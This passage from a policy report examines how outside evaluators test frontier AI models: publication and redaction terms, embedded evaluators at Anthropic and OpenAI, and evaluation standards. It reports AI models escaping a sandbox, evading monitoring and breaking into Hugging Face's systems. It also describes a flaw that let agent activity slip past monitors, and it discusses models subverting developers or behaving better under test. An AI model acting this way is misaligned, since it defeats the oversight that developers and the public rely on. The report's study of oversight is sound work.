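But METR had only an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone. In a footnote to the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI may well honour the understanding for years, but an evaluator could do little if a new manager decided not to. Readers also can't tell from published reports how often companies have blocked entire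 reports.

### What other developers allow

For its regular safety ratings, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks AI developers about their publication terms. Five companies answered the survey for its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

| Developer | Who could publish the findings | Longest access before release |
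|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Evaluators, without approval for tests run independently on the released model and after review for earlier tests; OpenAI also published excerpts and summaries | More than 2 weeks |
| xAI | Evaluators, after review | More than 5 weeks |
| Z.ai | Evaluators, without approval once the model was out | More than 3 weeks |
| Anthropic | Evaluators, after review; Anthropic also published summaries | No answer |
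| Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, in its own summary | More than 3 weeks |

The last column shows the companies in their best light, because the survey asked for the longest time that any evaluator had. Other evaluators may have had much less. Google DeepMind's testers delivered interim findings before the launch and continued testing afterwards. Anthropic's row covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had for less than a week. xAI reported the longest access but did not name its evaluators, so outsiders can't check this with them.

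Google DeepMind's arrangement gives evaluators the least control, because the company has "the final say" over what goes into its reports. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model completed six of the ten steps in a simulated cyberattack and would probably complete more with better tools. The company might truthfully report only that the model did not complete the attack. Readers would get a different impression than they would from the full findings, and the evaluator might have no right to correct it.

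The survey also offered a much stronger option, a promise in advance to publish an evaluator's independent report without redactions. This promise is valuable because the company makes it before knowing the results. One company, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that it had made this promise. But it also ticked three other arrangements, including one that allowed redactions. It explained that it "intend[ed] to share" its model with evaluators it preferred not to name, so it was probably describing a plan rather than a test that had already happened.

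No company chose that option in December. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), Z.ai said that it had not commissioned any outside testing before release, so there was no such testing for its generous terms to cover. OpenAI said in the same survey that some findings remain internal and that some evaluators prefer this, citing certain tests by the British and American government institutes. Governments can have their own reasons for secrecy, so a missing report does not always mean that the developer suppressed it.

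Contracts can also protect the evaluator's secrets. In the December survey, xAI, Z.ai and Google DeepMind said they did not log or keep evaluators' questions or the models' replies. OpenAI offered the same on request where technically feasible. These answers partly settle Bucknall and colleagues' doubt about whether evaluators get such terms, but they do not show whether anyone can verify them.

### METR's own secrecy rules

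Evaluators also restrict what their own staff can say. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to shared only within a small team. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model can see its replies, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR trains new staff with mock questioning and keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

Some of the rules are meant to stop people from working out secrets indirectly. Staff should not confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because someone who asked about enough models could deduce which ones it has. Staff should also keep sensitive details out of the names of calendar events, which appear on screens outside meeting rooms. They should not bet on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of.

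Any comment METR's staff make about a company has to rest on public information. They can criticise a company's published safety policy for lacking something METR recommends. But except in official communications, they should avoid remarks such as "no lab has anything close to this ability", which listeners might take as a hint about unreleased models.

These rules probably help METR get access, because a developer takes less risk in showing a new model to people this careful. They also prevent staff who have seen something worrying from hinting at it in public. The official report is therefore almost the only way for the public to find out, so the terms for publishing it matter more.

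### METR's pilot with four companies

METR tried a different arrangement in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested models that the companies used internally, read the models' reasoning and reviewed non-public evidence about whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside an AI company. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages about all four.

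According to METR's announcement, reproduced on backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed "but had no editorial control". This is an improvement on a general right of approval. If METR concluded that a company's monitoring had a serious gap, the company could remove the description of the gap but could not make METR call the monitoring adequate. However, readers would have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

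The pilot also let a company leave without the public being told. This may have helped METR recruit four competitors, since none of them risked bad press for leaving. But readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding. The four that stayed could be the ones with the least to hide, so their results are weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

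METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some of its judgement calls. No redaction clause would prevent this, because the evaluator softens the text before the company sees it. METR deserves credit for the admission, but readers still can't tell how much it softened its judgements.

METR's terms have improved since its first tests. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. By November 2026, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

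### How withheld reports mislead readers

Developers can mislead the public by blocking only a few reports, even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments, seven favourable and three unfavourable, and the developers approve all seven favourable reports but only one unfavourable one. Readers see eight reports, one of them unfavourable, and conclude that about 12 per cent of assessments find serious problems, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

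| Unfavourable reports published | Reports that readers see | Share that look unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 30% |
| 2 | 9 | 22% |
| 1 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 0 | 7 | 0% |

More generally, let u be the true share of unfavourable assessments, and let g and f be the chances that developers approve an unfavourable and a favourable one. Readers then see an unfavourable share of

ug / (ug + (1 − u)f)

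In the example, u is 0.3, g is 1/3 and f is 1, which gives 0.1/0.8, or 12.5 per cent. If developers blocked both kinds of result equally often, g and f would cancel out and readers would see the right share on average. The bias therefore comes from deciding what to publish after seeing the result, not from secrecy itself.

Registering assessments in advance would reduce the problem. Each evaluator would add an entry to a public list before starting, with the question, the method and the result that would count as unfavourable. In the example, readers would see ten entries and eight reports. Even without seeing the two missing reports, they could work out that between one and three of the ten were unfavourable, or 10 to 30 per cent. Without the list, they would not know that anything was missing. Medical researchers register clinical trials for much the same reason.

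Developers could object that a public entry reveals an unreleased model. To avoid this, evaluators could register the model under a codename, as METR already does internally, and add its real name after the launch. The entry would need a set date for unsealing even if the model never came out. Otherwise, a company could keep it sealed by cancelling the release. Registration would not stop an evaluator from softening its wording, and it would miss tests that a developer refused to allow.

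A right to disclose that a company withheld something can have much the same effect. If evaluators in the example could announce that the developers had blocked two reports, readers would have the same range of 10 to 30 per cent. The right also helps when a report is partly redacted, because the evaluator can say whether the missing evidence mattered to its conclusion.

For this to work well, evaluators would have to make a statement every time, including when the company removed nothing. Readers can infer very little from the absence of a sentence like "the company withheld nothing important" unless the evaluator includes it whenever it can.

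### Which restrictions the developers' reasons justify

Developers have good reasons to review reports. Anthropic says that some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. OpenAI reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR, which has more reason than most to object to such reviews, calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check that a report does not accidentally reveal their intellectual property.

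Trade secrets justify a good deal of secrecy about what the company tells the evaluator. A competitor could use leaked details of how a model was trained, and a company that feared a leak would stop sharing them. This supports the clauses on confidential information and review before publication. However, a score on the evaluator's own questions rarely reveals how the company built the model, so trade secrets do not justify treating all of the evaluator's work as confidential. They also do not explain why the publication terms should be secret, and OpenAI has published some of its own without obvious harm.

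The launch date is a more difficult case. Before a launch, competitors can learn from a score that a new model exists and roughly how good it is. That justifies delaying publication until the launch, or until a fixed date if there is no launch, but it doesn't justify withholding the score after that.

Some details are dangerous to publish no matter who owns them, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards or the missing step in making a weapon. A company can reasonably insist that an evaluator leave these out, but it can usually do so without suppressing the conclusion. For example, an evaluator could report that "the model gave an expert accurate help with a step that most novices get wrong", which is a serious warning but contains no instructions.

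OpenAI's distinction between public and unreleased models is also poorly suited to this danger. A prompt that defeats a public model's safeguards can do harm immediately, whereas few people could use one that works only on an unreleased checkpoint. Yet the researcher terms require approval for results from the checkpoint but not from the public model. The distinction makes much more sense as a way to protect trade secrets and launches.

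The risk of factual errors justifies giving the company a chance to comment on an evaluator's report. The evaluator may have used the wrong settings or misunderstood a document, and the company's staff are often best placed to notice. They can point out the error, and if the evaluator disagrees, the company can publish a reply. Correcting errors does not require a power to veto the report, which the company could just as easily use to block a correct finding.

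A contract that followed these reasons more closely would give the developer a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to mark particular passages as trade secrets or dangerous details. The evaluator would remove those passages, say that it had done so, and publish its own conclusions. METR's pilot and its later agreement with Anthropic already include some of these terms. METR could negotiate them because it was an established organisation with a law firm and had worked for the leading developers for several years. A university group asking for access to its first unreleased model has much less to bargain with and will probably have to sign whatever the company sends.

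## Outside evaluators working inside the labs

An evaluator that receives only a finished model can report only on that model, however generous its publication terms. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some outside evaluators work inside the companies, where they can use some of the systems that staff use, read internal documents and talk to employees. These embedded evaluators can study how a company trains, uses and monitors its models. But they work there at the company's invitation, and the company can remove some information from their reports.

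### What tests of a finished model miss

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later said it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" as a result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) gives this as its main example of what ordinary outside testing misses. An evaluator who received the finished model shortly before its release would have come too late to prevent the break-in, and could not have examined the monitoring that failed.

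Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for letting outsiders in earlier. A model could do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. And a model that recognises a formal test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. The Hugging Face incident supports much of this argument.

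A small pilot in March 2026 gives more direct evidence. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing a single software setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Questioning the model would not have revealed the flaw, because it was in the company's software.

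A visit to OpenAI that summer went less smoothly. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days there investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had too much material to analyse themselves in the time available, so they had to leave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

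Companies may worry that visiting evaluators will learn too many secrets. Charnock and colleagues argue that visitors can be easier to control than remote testers, whose login details a thief could steal. A visitor can work on a company laptop in a locked room, much as European Central Bank inspectors do at banks. But visitors also overhear conversations and pick up know-how that a competitor would value, so Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival developer. Some senior bank examiners in the United States must similarly wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised.

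### What Amodei and Altman promised

In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He considers them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on September 12 by promising independent evaluators employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea but committed their companies to very little.

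"Employee-like" access is open to interpretation, since a company's lawyers and the engineers who train its models can open very different files. Charnock and colleagues suggest a more exact standard, which is to give evaluators the same access as the company's own risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as their developers intend. They also suggest that if the company refuses a request, it should tell the evaluator why.

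Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published a few days after the pledges, acknowledges that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Each company has therefore settled its terms directly with the evaluators it chose.

### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead Accenture's work on the models'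 alignment and safeguards.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The two have also provisionally agreed on a study of OpenAI's monitoring.
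- Transluce, an AI research organisation, will review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| How many people | Six from METR | Six from Apollo |
| How long | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| What they see | For METR, much of what an employee would | Selected models, code, data, monitoring systems and staff, depending on the assessment |
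| Who may redact what | Anthropic may remove some non-public information but cannot veto METR's reports | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

News reports give different impressions of Anthropic's terms. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, writes that the company will not be able to silence the evaluators, while EconoTimes stresses that Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both accounts can be true, because a company that cannot block a report can still remove much of its evidence. METR's next report on Anthropic showed how much such redactions can matter.

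Anthropic plans to give one team broad access with no fixed end, whereas OpenAI plans to give several teams the material that OpenAI and the teams consider relevant to particular questions. A narrow question is easier to answer well in a few months, but an evaluator working on one is less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Finding such problems is one of the main reasons to work inside a company.

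Goodfire's role is the furthest from an independent check. OpenAI says its own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may help OpenAI build safer models, but the public should not count its work as outside scrutiny in the same sense as a report from METR or Apollo.

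### METR's report on AI research at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because a company whose models help build better models could advance too fast for its safety work to keep up or for any government to respond.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR made its estimate by placing the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Most of this work took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

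METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which have clear right answers. METR's main measurement was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
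| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

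METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If the rate of progress doubled and the causes add up, other changes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate (1 + 0.2 × 1), and AI would account for the rest. METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

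METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic researchers described "signs of life". According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

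METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and its terms allowed it to say whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of important evidence, covering both what it could discuss and what it could not. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they protected.

These disclosures let readers be reasonably confident that outsiders who took no payment from Anthropic saw several kinds of internal evidence and came to believe that progress had accelerated. Readers also know which types of evidence are missing, so they can avoid treating the published benchmark figures as METR's whole case.

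Readers cannot tell whether the missing evidence makes a doubling more likely than a 30 per cent increase. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret it. Another team might have settled on a different number from the same data. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

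The redactions are poor evidence that Anthropic was hiding something embarrassing, since a competitor would value details of its training methods whether or not they were embarrassing. But Anthropic's explanation does not rule that out, because a document can be both valuable to a rival and embarrassing, and only someone who has seen the material can judge whether this one is.

It is also unclear how unwelcome METR's main conclusion was to Anthropic. Faster progress alarms some people, but it may impress investors, and it supports Amodei's argument that the industry needs to slow down. We can therefore learn little from the conclusion's publication about how Anthropic would treat a finding that threatened its business.

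Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also cancelled a planned part of the assessment midway through, a check of how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding. But cancelling a check does more damage than redacting its result, because the evaluator never forms a view it could share. The public knows about the cancellation only because METR disclosed it.

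### A private report and a public one

METR's access did give readers one comparison they could not have made themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and gave METR a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

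METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible as a central estimate, but it left out Anthropic's own doubts, and an outsider with only the public version could not have known that.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's redaction rights did not prevent METR from publishing this direct disagreement on an important question.

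### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

On November 27 the chair of the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade asked Anthropic for the full assessment. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but that the missing material was highly commercially sensitive. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, and she called this a trade-off the company would keep assessing.

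The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but said Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by December 11. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic's stated reason is that publication could help other developers, but a confidential copy for a few legislators would help those developers only if somebody leaked it. More readers do make a leak more likely, but Anthropic has already accepted the same kind of risk with METR. It could reduce the risk further by letting committee members or their technical advisers read the report in a secure room without taking a copy.

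### OpenAI's terms for Apollo

Apollo will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. One will cover whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developers' control. The other will cover evaluations, internal use of the models and whether OpenAI could detect the relevant reasoning. According to Apollo's statement of the terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

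This is a clear improvement on the terms in the OpenAI contract excerpts from 2025, which let the company withhold approval without giving a reason. It will not settle every dispute, because a finding can be both unfavourable and confidential. If Apollo discovered that a monitoring system missed a third of the cases it should have caught, OpenAI could reasonably say that publishing the number would help an attacker. Apollo could then remove the number, keep the conclusion that the monitoring was inadequate and tell readers that it had removed the supporting evidence.

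Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo can look for the gap in the logs. If it has no access to those logs, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's claim before publishing it. OpenAI can decline, but Apollo may then disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

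The rule makes sense because employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip, and a casual remark is weak support for a public accusation. Attestation also puts the company's name behind the statement, which makes a false one more damaging to the company. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over the information that Apollo can't check. Readers who learn that OpenAI refused an attestation will know that something is missing, but may not know whether it was trivial.

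Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to describe such conditions and limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. Apollo seems to have used that freedom already. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo's own announcement is much warmer, saying that Apollo is "excited" about the pilot and mentioning only "scoped rules of access". Both describe limits, but the press report suggests that OpenAI imposed them, while the announcement suggests that the two sides agreed on them.

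Limits of this kind matter most when an evaluator finds nothing. One of the claims Apollo will test is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear case would disprove this, but confirming it would take nearly complete records. If there had been five attempts and Apollo saw a random 10 per cent of the records, its sample would have a 59 per cent chance (0.9^5) of containing none of the five. A report that Apollo "found no attempts" would mean very little unless Apollo also disclosed how much it had seen.

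### What employees can tell evaluators

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk, and OpenAI employees have had a reason to be careful. On October 8, 2026, about a month before OpenAI announced its four agreements, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers accused of sharing confidential information with METR.

A company can legitimately dismiss people who leak its secrets, even to an organisation with good intentions, and METR's relations with developers depend on it handling such secrets properly. But colleagues who hear about a case like this may decide it is safest to tell evaluators only what a manager has approved. Evaluators would then lose the informal conversations that are supposed to make working inside a company worthwhile. Charnock and colleagues note that staff may tell onsite reviewers about concerns they have not raised with management.

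Companies could reduce this problem by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish them for staying within those limits. Apollo's attestation rule could also help if it makes managers less afraid of what an employee might say. The company would still control publication of anything Apollo could not confirm, but Apollo would at least know what to investigate.

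### Critics and the evaluators' answers

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a common criticism in its title and discusses how to ensure that such access produces useful results. Evaluators could spend months in meetings and learn a great deal about a company without testing anything that others could check. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

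Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove each one. Readers then know what to look for in the report, and it is harder for an evaluator to fill it with general impressions. However, evaluators may spend less time on risks about which the developer has made no claim.

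Mowshowitz approves of the evaluators OpenAI picked and notes that the company invited them voluntarily, but he complains that the pilot falls short of what Altman promised on September 12. OpenAI described the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the US government, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI is retreating from the pledge but hopes that the pilot will lead to something fuller. He is right about the wording, since OpenAI offers evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs, and hardly any employee works under such a restriction. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

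Kalkar and her co-authors object to the whole trend. They argue that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few companies, and that getting used to evaluation on those companies' terms will narrow its purpose to what developers care about. For example, an employer who uses a model to screen job applicants needs to know how it treats those applicants, but evaluators who watch the model being trained in San Francisco may never ask about that. They also warn that evaluators who work this closely with companies are open to capture, meaning they come to serve the industry they are supposed to check.

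METR's record so far is some evidence against capture. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. An evaluator that wanted to please its host could easily have reported only the agreement.

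That example is weaker evidence about the future. METR has the same staff and donors as before, and has disclosed its social ties to AI companies, but its access now depends more on Anthropic's goodwill. In November it openly acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, but the pressure remains.

Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would remove some of it. Evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control, while the developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board and eventually to a government body. A company that had agreed to these terms in advance would find it harder to ignore a report or quietly cancel part of an assessment.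 But as long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company could still end it, so these proposals only partly answer Kalkar and her co-authors.

### Few universities take part

None of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have named is a university group. Accenture and Goodfire are businesses, and the others are specialist organisations that mostly work on AI safety. Academics have contributed more to designing these arrangements than to carrying out the assessments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, for example, has co-authors at Harvard and Stanford.

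The terms suit a specialist organisation much better than a university. Few academic groups could send six people to work at a company for four months during the teaching year. A waiting period before joining a rival developer would also be a serious drawback for a doctoral student about to look for a first job.

Academics could also take part without working inside a company long term. A company could let two or three professors with no ties to it read the evidence it had removed from a report, on its premises and under a secrecy agreement. They would then publish a short statement on whether that evidence supports the conclusion. For METR's November assessment, this would take a few people perhaps a week or two. Competitors would learn almost nothing from being told whether the removed evidence supports a doubling, and the public would no longer have to rely on METR's judgement alone.

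## The standards and laws that govern outside evaluation

METR and Apollo Research each negotiated their own terms for working inside AI companies. A university group approaching the same companies would have to do the same from a weaker position, unless it could point to a standard the company had already accepted. Evaluators, developers and government institutes have all proposed standards since 2025, and lawmakers have begun to write outside evaluation into codes and bills. The standards largely agree on how to describe a test, but most barely cover who pays for it and who may publish the results.

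### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published the standard AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations", in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. Transluce is also one of the four organisations that now work inside OpenAI, so the standard comes from the people it is meant to regulate.

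AEF-1 covers five subjects. Evaluators need enough access to the system and enough resources to test it. They must be free to analyse the results themselves, they must disclose conflicts of interest, and they must be open about their methods.

The standard, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This rules out an evaluator that the developer owns or directs. An ordinary fee is not obviously control, but an evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer might struggle to show that it meets the condition.

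AEF-1 requires clear disclosure of any potential conflict of interest relevant to the evaluation. Its specific questions include whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor, and whether a competitor owns part of the evaluator. METR has published completed checklists with its Frontier Risk Report and its November assessment of Anthropic.

Bak-Coleman uses an invented family to show how much the checklist's specific questions miss. A man leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and starts an evaluation organisation. Their father, who was asked to invest in the company, funds the new organisation through his charity. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, none of the specific questions would reveal any of this.

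The general duty would cover all of this if the evaluator took that duty seriously. METR disclosed its evaluator's job talks with Anthropic even though the checklist did not cover them, which shows that a willing evaluator can make the standard work, but an unwilling one could answer every question truthfully and reveal nothing. The rule on control has a similar gap. It covers only the developer under test, so a rival could control the evaluator without breaking it, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival held.

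Bak-Coleman also complains that the forum ignored decades of work on conflicts of interest. Nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI. It is about 19 pages long, compared with about one page for the policy that many medical journals share. The forum could fix most of these gaps by asking about recent jobs, pending job offers, relatives' interests and major donors' investments. Evaluators' hope of getting access to the next model would be harder to address, because almost all of them have it and disclosing it tells readers little.

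The AI Evaluator Forum set stricter conditions in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 200 people have signed. The forum asks that evaluators keep "full editorial control" and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It says AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, or have other significant business with them. It also asks companies to use several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

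Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business, because Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code. METR meets that condition but has only part of the editorial control the letter asks for. In November it chose its own conclusions but could not publish most of the evidence that had persuaded it.

### STREAM

AEF-1 covers the relationship between an evaluator and a developer, while STREAM, a standard from August 2025, covers what a developer tells readers about a test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They work at METR, SecureBio, Stanford and the research organisation GovAI, among other places, and consulted 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies.

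The STREAM standard is a list of questions in six groups: the threat, the test and its scoring, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, human results for comparison, and the conclusions. Suppose a system card states that a model "scored 62 per cent on a virology test, below expert level". Under STREAM, the developer would have to add how many questions there were, who or what graded the answers, which version of the model took the test, and whether its safeguards were on. The developer would also have to say who the experts were and how they took the test.

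These details can change what the result means. If the test had 100 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a score of 62 runs from about 52 to 71. If the experts averaged 66, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the safeguards were on, some wrong answers may have been refusals.

The details also matter when developers adapt outside tests. McCaslin and colleagues mention ProtocolQA, a published benchmark about laboratory procedures. For its report on o3, OpenAI changed the questions from multiple choice to open answers to make the test harder and more realistic. The change was probably an improvement, but unless the report explained it, a reader who compared OpenAI's score with scores on the original would draw the wrong conclusion.

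Some of the questions about conclusions are awkward for companies. Developers should state what result would have proved them wrong and whether they decided this in advance. They should also describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean and say how long staff had to interpret them before the release. If staff had only two days, that would suggest the test could have had little influence on the decision to release.

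If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer should give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Readers then don't have to rely on the company's word alone.

STREAM measures how well a company reports a test, so a poor test can do well if the company describes it fully. Its checklist doesn't cover who paid for the test or who owns it. A developer could complete the checklist for a benchmark it had commissioned, as OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, without mentioning that it owned the benchmark's questions.

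### What developers recommend

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what the forum's member companies do or are considering, without claiming to set a standard. It lists three possible roles for outside assessors. They can confirm a company's own work, for example by rerunning a test on which the model scored just below a danger threshold. They can test the same safety claim with their own methods, as METR does. Or they can supply expertise the company lacks, for example when a biologist designs a test for the company to use internally.

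These jobs need different amounts of independence. The biologist in the third job works much like a contractor, and the public may never hear of the test. The forum accepts that a company's own staff can do the second job if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the first tests. So a reader who sees that a model had "third-party assessment" in the forum's sense needs to know which job the third party did.

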